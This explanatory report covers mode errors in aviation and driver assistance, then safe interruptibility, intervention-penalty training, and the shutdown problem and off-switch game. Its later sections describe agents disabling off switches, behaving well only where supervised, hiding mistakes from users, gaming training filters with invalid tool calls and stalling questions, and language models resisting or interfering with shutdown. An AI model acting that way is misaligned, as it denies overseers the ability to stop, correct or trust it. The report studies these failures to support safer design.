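Even if an agent's stop control passes every test, its user can still be wrong about who is in control. A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same input. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, explains that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input differently depending on the mode. Designers can therefore help the user keep track of the mode or reduce how much the user has to track.

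### What airline pilots believed about their automation

*Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, a review by Sarter, dates the first reports of mode errors in automated cockpits to the late 1980s. In an early experiment, described in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots each fly a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen already flew the aircraft for a living, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor acted as co-pilot and air traffic controller during the hour-long flight, which included events and questions designed to reveal what the pilots believed about the automation.

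Just before take-off, the researchers asked each of the 20 pilots how to abort the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, pushes the thrust levers forward to take-off power. A pilot who pulls the levers back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push them forward again. Sixteen pilots left out that step, and only three of them realised their mistake when asked directly about the autothrottle. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure.

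Later in the flight, the researchers cut the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The matching symbols disappeared from the main display, but some pilots who were looking straight at it took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods conclude that a missing symbol is a poor way to indicate a fault.

Most of the pilots handled routine tasks well, so ordinary flights would rarely have exposed these gaps. The experienced group did much better on only three tasks, but the other group had only six people, so the study could have missed smaller differences. The pilots only described how they would abort the take-off. If they had had to do it, some might have noticed the levers moving and held them back.

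### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

In July 2013, a Boeing 777 struck a sea wall while landing at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the sequence of events in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The aircraft was too high on its approach, so the pilot selected an autopilot mode that he expected to make it descend faster. But the aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

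At 500 feet the aircraft had slowed to its correct approach speed of 137 knots, but the engines were still idling and it kept slowing. The crew noticed the low speed at about 200 feet. They did not try to abort the landing until the aircraft was below 100 feet, when it could no longer climb away.

The pilot told investigators he had believed the autothrottle was "always working", even in HOLD, according to UPI's news report *NTSB* (2013). Two pilots from his training class said an instructor had warned them that the autothrottle would not re-engage from that mode.

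Mode confusion was only part of the cause. The NTSB also blamed the crew's handling of the descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and late decision to abort, and listed fatigue as a contributing factor. But it found that the automation was complex and that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described it inadequately. For example, the crew switched off both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, but never had both off at once. If they had, the autothrottle would have held 137 knots.

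### Three false beliefs and the harm they do

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, attributes mode problems to difficulty in identifying the current mode, understanding its behaviour and predicting what comes next. When a person and a machine share controls, mistakes about the current mode cause different kinds of harm depending on which one the person thinks is in control.

| False belief | Example | Typical harm |
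|---|---|---|
| The machine is in control, when it isn't | The Asiana crew relied on the autothrottle to maintain speed | Nobody does the task |
| The machine isn't in control, when it is | A pilot pulls back the thrust levers, and the autothrottle pushes them forward | The person and machine work against each other |
| The machine will do one thing next, when it will do another | The Asiana pilot selected a mode to descend, and the aircraft climbed | The person is surprised and may correct it badly |

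One of these errors can lead to another. The unexpected climb prompted the Asiana pilot to pull back the levers, which put the autothrottle into the mode he misunderstood.

The most dangerous error also depends on the machine. A car may crash within seconds if nobody is steering it, while invoices that nobody is entering are usually just processed late. On a desktop, the greater danger is an agent that is still acting when its user thinks it has stopped, because it may overwrite the user's corrections or send an email the user meant to hold back.

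### Looking for disagreements before anyone uses the machine

Designers can find some of these errors on paper, using a formal method that Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published in 2002. The designer describes the machine as a set of states and the events that move it between them, then describes the user's beliefs in the same way, based on the display and the manual. Starting from a matching pair of states, the designer applies every possible event to both descriptions and records each pair that results. A pair is an error if the two states differ in a way that matters for the task.

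Take a desktop agent with three states: agent acting, paused, and person in control. It follows these rules:

- Pressing Esc pauses the agent.
- Clicking "Take over" while the agent is paused gives the person control.
- Clicking "Resume" restarts the agent, but only if the person has taken over.
- A paused agent restarts by itself after 30 seconds without input.

The user thinks Esc gives them control immediately and that the agent stays stopped until they click "Resume". They don't know about the timer or that they need to click "Take over". The table shows what can happen.

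| Event | Actual state | State the user believes in | Do they agree about whether the agent is acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task starts | Agent acting | Agent acting | Yes |
| The user presses Esc | Paused | Person in control | Yes |
| After Esc, 30 seconds pass without input | Agent acting | Person in control | **No** |
| After Esc, the user clicks "Resume" at once | Paused | Agent acting | **No** |

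If the user stops the agent to read a document, it starts clicking again while they read. If they click "Resume" and leave for lunch, the agent still does nothing until the timer runs out.

Removing the timer fixes the problem for the person who is reading but makes it worse for the one at lunch, because the agent now stays paused indefinitely. The designer also has to make "Resume" work from the paused state. After both changes, the user's belief about whether the agent is acting is always correct. The user no longer needs to distinguish "paused" from "person in control", so the designer can combine them and remove the "Take over" button.

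The two states should stay separate if they differ in some other important way. For example, if the agent takes screenshots while paused but not while the person is in control, a user who presses Esc and types a password would expose it to the agent. The pair in the second row would then also be an error.

A real system may have too many pairs to check by hand, but software can do the search. Degani and Heymann used their method to analyse pilots' interaction with an airliner's autopilot. The method's result depends on how accurately the user's beliefs are described. It also assumes that the user notices everything the display shows, which the Asiana crew would not have done even with a perfect manual.

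### What drivers believe their cars are doing

Drivers' beliefs differ, so a designer can't check just one set. In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 838 people about who controls a partly automated car after the driver intervenes. About 46% thought that turning the wheel would make the driver responsible for speed, and 47% thought the same about the distance to the vehicle ahead. In all nine brands the researchers compared, the car continues to control both. A driver who got this wrong might steer into an empty lane and be surprised when the car accelerated.

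On average, fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know", so most people at least thought they knew. But the questions were about imagined situations, and only 229 of the people had used both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. People were also asked who would mainly perform each task, which is hard to answer when a car only assists with the steering.

Steering rules also differ between brands. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ford and Nissan systems kept lane centring on while the driver steered within the lane, whereas Tesla and General Motors systems did not. The study surveyed 1,260 owners of these four makes, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Human Drivers in Self-Driving Vehicles Need Nudges* (2024), and many assumed their car shared the steering when it didn't. After a small correction, such a driver might expect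 lane centring to help when it has already switched off.

Some car owners don't know which driver assistance systems they have. *Do I have it?* surveyed 1,487 US owners whose cars came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. It found that 17.1% wrongly believed their car lacked adaptive cruise control and 29.4% wrongly believed it lacked lane keeping.

Surveys measure what people believe, not what they do on the road. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) observed 16 people who each drove for about 45 minutes on a public highway in Gothenburg. The car offered manual driving, Level 2 assistance and a simulated Level 3 mode, in which a hidden driver in the back seat took control.

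| What happened | Drivers, out of 16 | Possible false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 3 | The machine is still in control |
| Took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 5 | The machine is doing more than it is |
| Were unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | The car will return to Level 2 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 3 | The machine still needs help |

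The drivers who switched off Level 2 did so by pressing the brake or accelerator. They noticed only after some time, didn't understand why it had happened, and did it again later. Three drivers were unsure of the mode after a takeover request. Two of them had expected the car to go back to Level 2, which they had been using before, but it had returned to manual driving. If a driver had acted on that expectation, nobody would have been steering.

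What drivers do is imperfect evidence of what they believe. In two of the 11 cases of hands-off driving, the driver's hands hovered by the wheel, perhaps to test what the car would do. The participants were also new to the car, so some of these errors might disappear with practice. The study shows that these errors happen, but with only 16 participants, it gives little idea of how common they are among owners.

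### Comparing the remedies

**Having fewer modes** is the remedy with the most direct support. Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison by Feldhütter and others, in which drivers made more mode errors when they alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 than when they had only Level 2. The NTSB also called for simpler automation after the Asiana crash. The drawback is that removing modes removes functions. For example, the driver of a car without Level 3 is never free to read.

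Designers can also remove transitions between modes. A UNECE regulation requires that driver assistance be off each time the driver starts the engine, and that switching it off does not automatically start another system that continuously steers or controls speed. However, UNECE also tells manufacturers to prevent rapid fluctuation between stand-by and active, which implies that a system may still switch between the two by itself.

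**Continuous status displays.** A display that always shows the mode helps someone who was looking away when the mode changed, but people often overlook such displays. Three pilots in the Asiana cockpit missed the word HOLD on the display. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that people in a driving simulator took longer to look at the speedometer during automated driving than during a handover or takeover. A small symbol beside the speedometer may therefore go unseen for longest while the automation is on.

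Better graphics may not prevent mode confusion. *Mind Over Matter* also describes 16 drivers who used Level 2 and simulated Level 3 automation on a public highway, with two different displays. Mode confusion and other errors occurred with both, and the paper argues that the problem extends beyond the interface to drivers' expectations. A display should at least show the mode where the person is already looking. On a desktop, the agent could put a coloured border around the window it is using and change the border when it stops.

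**Sounds at transitions.** A sound can reach someone who is looking elsewhere, and it makes drivers respond faster to a takeover request. But people can hear a sound without knowing what changed. In a 2020 road study by Wilson and others, which Kim and colleagues describe, drivers did not notice they had accidentally switched off the automation, even though the car signalled it with both a sound and a visual cue.

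Critics of alerts argue that people will ignore extra ones, which is a better argument against frequent alerts than against all alerts. The testers who approved more dangerous commands as permission requests accumulated give the critics some support. Suppose an agent changes state 40 times a day, and the user asked for 38 of those changes. If every change makes a sound, the user learns nothing new from 38 of them. The user is much more likely to notice a sound if it plays only for the two unrequested changes.

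An alert can also warn about a dangerous result instead of a change of mode. The Asiana aircraft had a low-speed alert, but its designers had intended it for cruising flight. The NTSB proposed one for landing that would account for altitude and the time engines need to respond. Such an alert could help even a crew that misunderstood the autothrottle, if it came early enough.

**Deliberate confirmation.** Requiring a separate action prevents accidental changes of mode, and UNECE requires such an action to switch on driver assistance. But people can forget the extra step. The pilots Sarter and Woods studied had to enter a new target, such as an altitude or route, and then activate a mode that would follow it. Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots forgot to activate the mode at least once, so the aircraft didn't follow the target they had entered.

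A person can also act deliberately without understanding the result. Drivers in the Gothenburg study left Level 3 by holding down two steering-wheel buttons at once, which is hard to do by accident, yet three were still unsure what they had switched to. The confirmation could state what the person is now responsible for, such as "You now control steering and speed". The study didn't test such wording, so its benefit is uncertain.

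Training may help too. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which trained drivers made fewer mode errors. But the Asiana pilot's classmates remembered a warning about the behaviour he misunderstood, so a designer shouldn't rely on one explanation given months before it is needed.

The evidence favours removing unnecessary modes and automatic restarts first, because that works even when nobody is watching the display. The remaining modes need to be visible whenever they are active, and sounds are best kept for changes the person didn't request. Confirmation works better on a desktop, where forgetting to confirm usually just delays the work, than in a car, where the driver may already have relaxed, believing the system is on.

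### A stopped agent that still holds the computer

A user could misread the state of a stopped session in the command-line version of Claude. After the user presses Esc, the session stops acting but keeps its lock on the computer until it exits. The user's permission for Claude to control particular apps also lasts for the whole session, according to Anthropic. The stopped session is therefore ready to act again, like a car on stand-by.

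A user might assume that a session is either using the computer or has nothing to do with it. In fact there are three possibilities:

| Is Claude acting? | Does the session hold the lock? | When this happens |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Before Claude first uses the computer, or after the session exits |
| Yes | Yes | While Claude is clicking and typing |
| No | Yes | After the user presses Esc, or after Claude finishes a task |

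The user doesn't know about the state in the last row, and could misread it in either direction. Suppose they press Esc, start a second session and get an error because another session is using the computer. They might conclude that Claude is still clicking somewhere, and waste time looking for damage.

Alternatively, they might think Esc has withdrawn Claude's access. If they later ask the first session why an invoice total looks wrong, Claude could open the accounting program to check, without asking for permission again. An attentive user would soon see the notice that Claude is using the computer, but someone who stepped away after asking the question might miss it.

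These are possible misreadings of a documented design, not recorded accidents. The lock can't move the pointer, and Anthropic's guide doesn't describe Claude restarting by itself after Esc. A permanent line in the terminal could prevent both misreadings with little effort, such as "Stopped. This session still has access to your approved apps. Exit to release the computer."

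## Training agents that can be interrupted

An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, may learn to avoid interruptions if they reduce that reward. A clear status line can tell a user that the agent has stopped, but it doesn't affect what the agent learns from being stopped.

### The robot that stays indoors

Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or carry boxes in from outside. Suppose the reward is 1.0 for a trip outside and 0.8 for the same time spent sorting, because the owner cares more about the boxes outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so the reward for the trip is 0. The average reward for a trip is then 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.8, so a robot that counts interrupted trips learns to stay inside. The original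 example uses a reward of 0.6 for sorting, with the same result.

If the reward for sorting is 0.8, the robot learns to sort instead of fetching boxes from the yard whenever people interrupt more than 20% of its trips. The robot hasn't resisted anyone, but the boxes stay in the yard. If the owner later builds a roof over the yard, the robot will keep sorting until it has tried enough trips to revise its estimate.

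Whether a robot is wrong to learn from interruptions depends on whether its reward already describes the task correctly. Orseau and Armstrong assume that it does, so interruptions should add nothing to it. Many robotics researchers assume instead that the reward is missing or incomplete and that a person's interventions can help fill it in.

### A definition of safe interruptibility

In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. The interruption signal $I(s)$ is 1 if someone has pressed the button in situation $s$, and 0 otherwise. The substitute policy $\pi_{INT}$ is what the agent does when interrupted, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff. The probability of obeying the signal is $\theta$. The agent therefore takes action $a$ with probability

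$$P(a \mid s) = \theta I(s)\,\pi_{INT}(a \mid s) + (1 - \theta I(s))\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi$ is its own policy. If $\theta$ is 0.9 and someone has pressed the button, the agent follows the substitute policy with a 90% chance at each step.

The stop button works only some of the time so that the robot can still learn. If people interrupted every trip and the robot always obeyed, it would never carry a box and so never learn what a trip is worth. The scheme therefore lets $\theta$ start below 1 and requires it to approach 1 over time.

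An agent is safely interruptible if, for every signal and substitute policy, there is a schedule for $\theta$ under which

$$V^*_t - V^{\pi}_t \to 0$$

$V^*_t$ is the expected future reward under the best possible policy, and $V^{\pi}_t$ is the expected future reward under the policy the agent has learned. Both start from the agent's situation at time $t$ and assume no further interruptions. The agent eventually acts as if nobody will interrupt it again. A safely interruptible robot would keep going out for boxes however often it rained.

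### Why Q-learning meets the definition and Sarsa doesn't

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning methods. Both keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, which estimate the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step they update one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,(r + \gamma N)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The methods differ only in $N$, the estimated value of what comes next. Q-learning uses the highest value in the table for the new situation, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes next.

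Suppose the robot's step outside itself earns no reward. The robot then either carries a box, for a reward of 1.0, or obeys the signal and stops, for a reward of 0. The table ignores discounting and exploration, and assumes the robot obeys every signal.

| Method | Next action used in the update | Estimated value of going outside | Choice, if sorting pays 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one, carrying | 1.0 | Go outside |
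| Sarsa | The actual one, which is stopping half the time | 0.5 | Stay inside |
| Repaired Sarsa | One drawn from the robot's own policy, carrying | 1.0 | Go outside |

Sarsa correctly estimates the reward the robot receives when people keep interrupting it, but under the definition, the algorithm should ignore the effect of those interruptions. This can be fixed with a small change to the update after an interruption, which replaces the forced action with one the robot's own policy would have chosen.

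Q-learning's guarantee depends on which action the software records. If a person stops the robot but the log lists its action as "carry", the zero reward lowers the estimated value of carrying. Q-learning then also assigns a trip a value of 0.5 and keeps the robot inside.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to other ways of altering an agent's actions. It also tested the three methods above and evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and keep those that earn the most reward. In a small grid world with an off switch, ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and repaired Sarsa generally left it alone.

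However, ignoring interruptions has a drawback. In another grid world, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Agents trained with the two methods that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, because they ignored this change to their actions too.

A third experiment gave the agent a choice between a simulated task and a real one. Cheating earned a reward of 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality, while honest work earned 0 and 2. Before letting the agent do the real task, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulation. If the agent cheated there, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a penalty of 3. Each method learned the same behaviour in all 100 runs.

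| Method | Task chosen | Behaviour in the simulation | Behaviour in reality | Reward for the chosen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and repaired Sarsa | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulated | Cheats | Would try to cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Cheats | 3 |

Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that receive the least reward may be the most desirable, because the supervisor can see that the reward is flawed. An agent trained with evolution strategies behaved well only where the supervisor was checking.

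### What the proofs assume

The guarantees for Q-learning and repaired Sarsa hold only under these conditions:

- There are finitely many situations, the agent can get from any of them to any other, and the current one contains everything relevant to predicting the next.
- Rewards have upper and lower limits.
- The learning rates for each entry in the table add up to infinity, but their squares don't. A rate of 1/n on the nth update satisfies this.
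- The agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, even with interruptions, while its rate of random exploration falls towards zero.

One schedule that satisfies the last condition explores with probability $c/\ln t$ at step $t$ and obeys the signal with probability $1 - c'/\ln t$, where $c$ and $c'$ are at most 1. If $c'$ is 1, the agent still has a 7% chance of ignoring the signal at step one million. A smaller $c'$ makes the agent more obedient but slows its learning about the situations in which people interrupt it. A 7% failure rate would be unacceptable for a factory arm swinging towards someone. The arm's designer would have to make the stop unconditional and give up the guarantee for situations in which people interrupt it, or do the risky part of the training in simulation.

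The proofs also describe only what happens in the limit, so they don't show how biased an agent might be after a week of training. *Enter the Matrix* instead proposes switching the interrupted agent into a simulation where it seems to keep earning reward. If the simulation is convincing, the agent loses nothing from the interruption.

### When one agent learns from another's interruptions

Making each agent safely interruptible may not be enough when several learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car gets more reward for travelling fast, so it learns to follow too closely, despite a small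 penalty for doing so. Adam can still brake, but when he sees snow ahead, he is afraid to because Bob's car is so close.

The best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the original definition with one that has two requirements. Agents must keep exploring, and the probability of interruption must not affect how they update their value estimates, given the same situation and action. Q-learning meets this definition if every agent sees what all the others did and learns values for their combined actions. Bob's car can then attribute the slower journey to Adam's braking.

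Learning a value for every combination of agents' actions takes much more computation as the number of agents grows, so many systems let each agent learn only about its own actions. Q-learning does not meet the requirement in these systems. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point when their choices match, and people often force the second agent to choose 1. The first agent learns that choosing 0 rarely earns a point, but can't tell that interruptions are the reason.

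The proposed remedy is to tell every agent when someone interrupts any of them, and to discard those steps. This can waste a lot of data. If each of ten agents has a 10% chance of being interrupted at any step, the system would discard about 65% of its steps (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Discarding interrupted steps is also safe only if the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on the step's outcome. If staff marked a step as interrupted only after a car had skidded, the cars would learn from the remaining data that roads are never slippery.

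### Learning from a person's corrections

Robotics researchers often want a robot to learn from interruptions rather than ignore them, because a takeover shows where the robot went wrong. The simplest way for a robot to learn from people is to copy recorded demonstrations, but a small error can take it into a situation that no demonstration covered, where it makes larger errors. DAgger addresses this by letting the robot act and recording which action an expert would choose in the situations it reaches. In one common version, control switches randomly between the robot and the expert, so the expert's steering sometimes has no effect.

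*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the person decide when to take over. The driver then has full control until they hand it back, and the learner adds only their actions during the takeover to its training data. The researchers tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles. They compared it with DAgger and with a policy trained only by copying, giving each method 10,000 recorded actions to start and about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In tests with a real car and simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the copying policy had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers caution that they had too little data from the real car for firm conclusions.

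HG-DAgger has no reward that an interruption could reduce, so the learner has no incentive to avoid interruptions. But it copies the correction without learning from when the person intervened. If a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, the car may learn to brake hard at the last moment instead of slowing down much earlier.

### Treating an intervention as a penalty

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the timing of interventions as the training signal. The step just before an intervention earns a reward of −1 and every other step earns 0, so the agent learns to behave in ways that people don't interrupt. The person has to recognise mistakes but doesn't have to be good at the task.

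In one simulated walking task, the supervisor's walking scored about 20 on a scale where the reference expert scores 100. RLIF reached 103, compared with 12 for HG-DAgger, but the simulated supervisor could use a separate, better judge to decide when to step in. When it stepped in at random, RLIF scored only 19. With a person supervising a real robot arm, RLIF took about 20 minutes to learn to fit a peg into a tight hole with a 100% success rate. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate.

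Later methods make weaker assumptions about people or combine the penalty with other signals. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several steps before each takeover, because the mistake may have come earlier. It penalises only the first few takeovers in an attempt, so the penalties don't outweigh the reward for finishing the task. *Q-OIL* (2026) analyses real corrections and finds that they are often imperfect and can diverge from what the robot is learning to do. It uses them to speed up learning, but not as the standard to reach.

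Some researchers are also automating the supervisor. In *UniIntervene* (2026), a learned module decides when to interrupt the robot and how the robot should recover, and the objective penalizes each intervention. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), also lets the module decide when to return control, but a human can still take over as an external safety backstop.

### Avoiding interventions without doing better work

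A penalty for interventions can reward the wrong behaviour even when the agent can't deceive anyone. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander with a supervisor that stepped in only when the craft descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF, which penalises interventions, avoided all of them by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

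Pronovost and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Unless the interventions rule out nearly everything except good work, many policies avoid them equally well, and RLIF has no reason to prefer the useful ones. Their remedy, RIFT, starts from an earlier policy $\pi_0$ that knows something about the task. At each step the agent's expected reward is

$$-\phi - \omega D$$

where $\phi$ is the probability of an intervention, $D$ measures how far the new policy departs from $\pi_0$, and $\omega$ sets the weight of that departure. With this objective, the lander learned to land. RIFT does depend on $\pi_0$ containing useful information. When the researchers built a $\pi_0$ from the intervention signal alone, it succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed that. All of their supervisors were simulated, so they haven't shown how RIFT responds to real people.

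A further problem arises if the agent can influence whether its user notices a mistake. The number of interventions depends on both how many mistakes the agent makes and the share its user notices, so the agent could halve its penalties and earn the same reward by halving either one.

Several features of a training setup make the second route possible:

- **The agent affects what the person sees.** A desktop agent might get fewer interruptions by working in windows that its user rarely opens.
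- **The agent can make stepping in costly.** Bob's car does this by following so closely that Adam is afraid to brake.
- **The agent can choose where it works.** In Langlois and Everitt's experiment, ordinary Sarsa chose the simulated task, which had no supervisor.
- **The agent can reach the controls.** It might lock the operator out or disable the off switch.

The peg-fitting arm had few such options, because its operator could watch the whole task. It could still have avoided visible mistakes by hardly moving, but a real operator would probably step in if the arm stalled.

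Commercial training has produced similar behaviour. Cursor's *real time rl for composer* describes training a coding model, Composer, on feedback from its users. The company initially discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. These cases show that discarding data can create an incentive when the model affects which data the company discards, although neither involved an agent avoiding a stop button.

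A developer can check for this by having someone review a random sample of finished tasks, including those nobody interrupted. If interventions fall by half while the reviewers find as many mistakes as before, users have probably started to miss more mistakes. The developer could then base the penalty on the reviewers' findings instead, as long as the agent can't tell which tasks they will check.

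### Planning agents and language models

The proofs for Q-learning concern what an agent learns from being interrupted, but a planning agent can predict the effects of a stop button that nobody has ever pressed. If its world model includes the button, the agent may work out that disabling the button would protect future reward. Orseau and Armstrong prove the weaker form of their result, in which only the average shortfall has to vanish, for one idealised planner. But no computer could run that planner, and the proof doesn't extend to practical ones. Planning agents need a reason to leave the button alone, and the off-switch game and the theorems on corrigibility are attempts to provide one.

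The proofs also don't cover large neural networks, because these have no separate table entry for each situation. El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that a network may learn too much from the situations that interruptions push it into. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can be made safe. Developers commonly use these methods to train language models.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) adapts one of these methods, PPO, for drones. While a supervisor has control, the network keeps proposing actions, but those steps don't directly push its policy towards or away from any action. A second network still learns to predict rewards from what the drone actually did, including during the override, so an interruption could change how the drone behaves before being interrupted, much as it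 does in ordinary Sarsa.

For language models, the evidence comes from tests of behaviour. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reviews two such studies. Perez and others (2023) found that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. Schlatter and others (2026) found that some models with access to tools interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. *ShutdownMod* (2026) warns that fixed test scenarios can leak into training data, so it adds shutdown requests at different points in records of existing tasks.

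None of these tests shows that interruptions during training caused the behaviour. A model could also have learned it from text about machines that resist shutdown, or from rewards for finishing tasks. To separate these causes, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, interrupt only one, and then give both the same shutdown tests.

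## Giving an agent reason to accept interruption

A planning agent may have a reason to disable its stop button, because being switched off would leave its task unfinished. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) used the term "shutdown problem" for the problem of designing an agent that has no such reason.

### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues use a model with three steps. The agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written a normal goal, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown goal, which rewards the agent for shutting down safely. They want to combine these into one goal that meets five criteria:

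1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An agent can be rewarded for its task if nobody presses the shutdown button and for shutting down if someone does, but the size of the shutdown reward is difficult to choose. Suppose finishing the task earns a reward of 10, there is a 30% chance of a press, and blocking the button or getting it pressed would each reduce the agent's reward by 1. If the reward for shutting down is $c$, the expected reward is 7 + 0.3$c$ for leaving the button alone, 9 for blocking it, and $c$ − 1 for getting it pressed. The agent therefore blocks the button if $c$ is below about 6.7 and gets itself shut down if $c$ is above about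 11.4. Soares and colleagues warn that in the second case, an agent that couldn't reach its own button might do deliberate harm so that the programmers would press it.

The safe range narrows as interfering gets easier. If interfering costs only 0.03, $c$ has to be between 9.9 and 10.04.

Soares and colleagues also considered adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button. They rejected this because the agent would still gain by interfering, so it would search for methods the penalties didn't cover. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to look for such methods.

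### Paying the agent for what it loses

Utility indifference sets the shutdown reward equal to what the agent would have received by continuing. In the example, that reward is 10, so pressing the shutdown button neither helps nor harms the agent.

The weakness is that an agent with nothing to lose from a shutdown has no reason to stay ready for one. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, explain that such an agent plans its early actions as if no shutdown instruction could arrive. It therefore has no reason to repair a frayed wire to the shutdown button. It may also start a helper program that ignores the button, which breaks the fourth criterion. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets a stricter aim, in which the agent wants to preserve the switch even if it can modify itself.

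*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that calculates the compensating reward only once the agent has reached a situation where people could shut it down. Because the calculation comes so late, the agent may still gain by avoiding those situations.

A later method, causal indifference, makes the agent plan both for the button being pressed and for it not being pressed, while ignoring its own influence on which happens. This agent would repair the button's wire and avoid building disobedient helpers. However, it still has no reason to give people the information they need to decide whether to stop it.

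*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents agents that it says satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria and a sixth. Soares and colleagues also give a broader, informal definition of corrigibility, under which an agent must not deceive its programmers and should repair broken safety measures. In a later review, Carey and Everitt conclude that no existing algorithm meets every part of that definition.

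### The off-switch game

Another approach gives the agent a reason to let the person decide. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study an agent that tries to benefit a person but is unsure what the person wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the agent off.

Suppose the action is worth +2 to the person with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0 on average, and switching off is also worth 0. A person who always judges correctly allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average.

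Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person is never worse than the alternatives. If $U$ is the value of the action, the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \min\{P(U>0)\,E[U \mid U>0],\ P(U<0)\,E[-U \mid U<0]\}$$

The first term is the benefit the agent would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Both are 1.2 in the example. The result depends on the person's choice carrying information about whether the action is good. If lightning were equally likely to switch the agent off whether the action was good or bad, waiting for it would never beat the better of acting at once and switching itself off.

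If the person errs with probability $e$, they may stop a good action, which loses 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, or allow a bad one, which loses 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Waiting is therefore worth 1.2 − 2.4$e$, which is positive as long as $e$ is below 0.5.

A more confident agent tolerates fewer mistakes, as the table shows for the same two payoffs.

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which the agent acts alone |
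|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 99% | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 0% |

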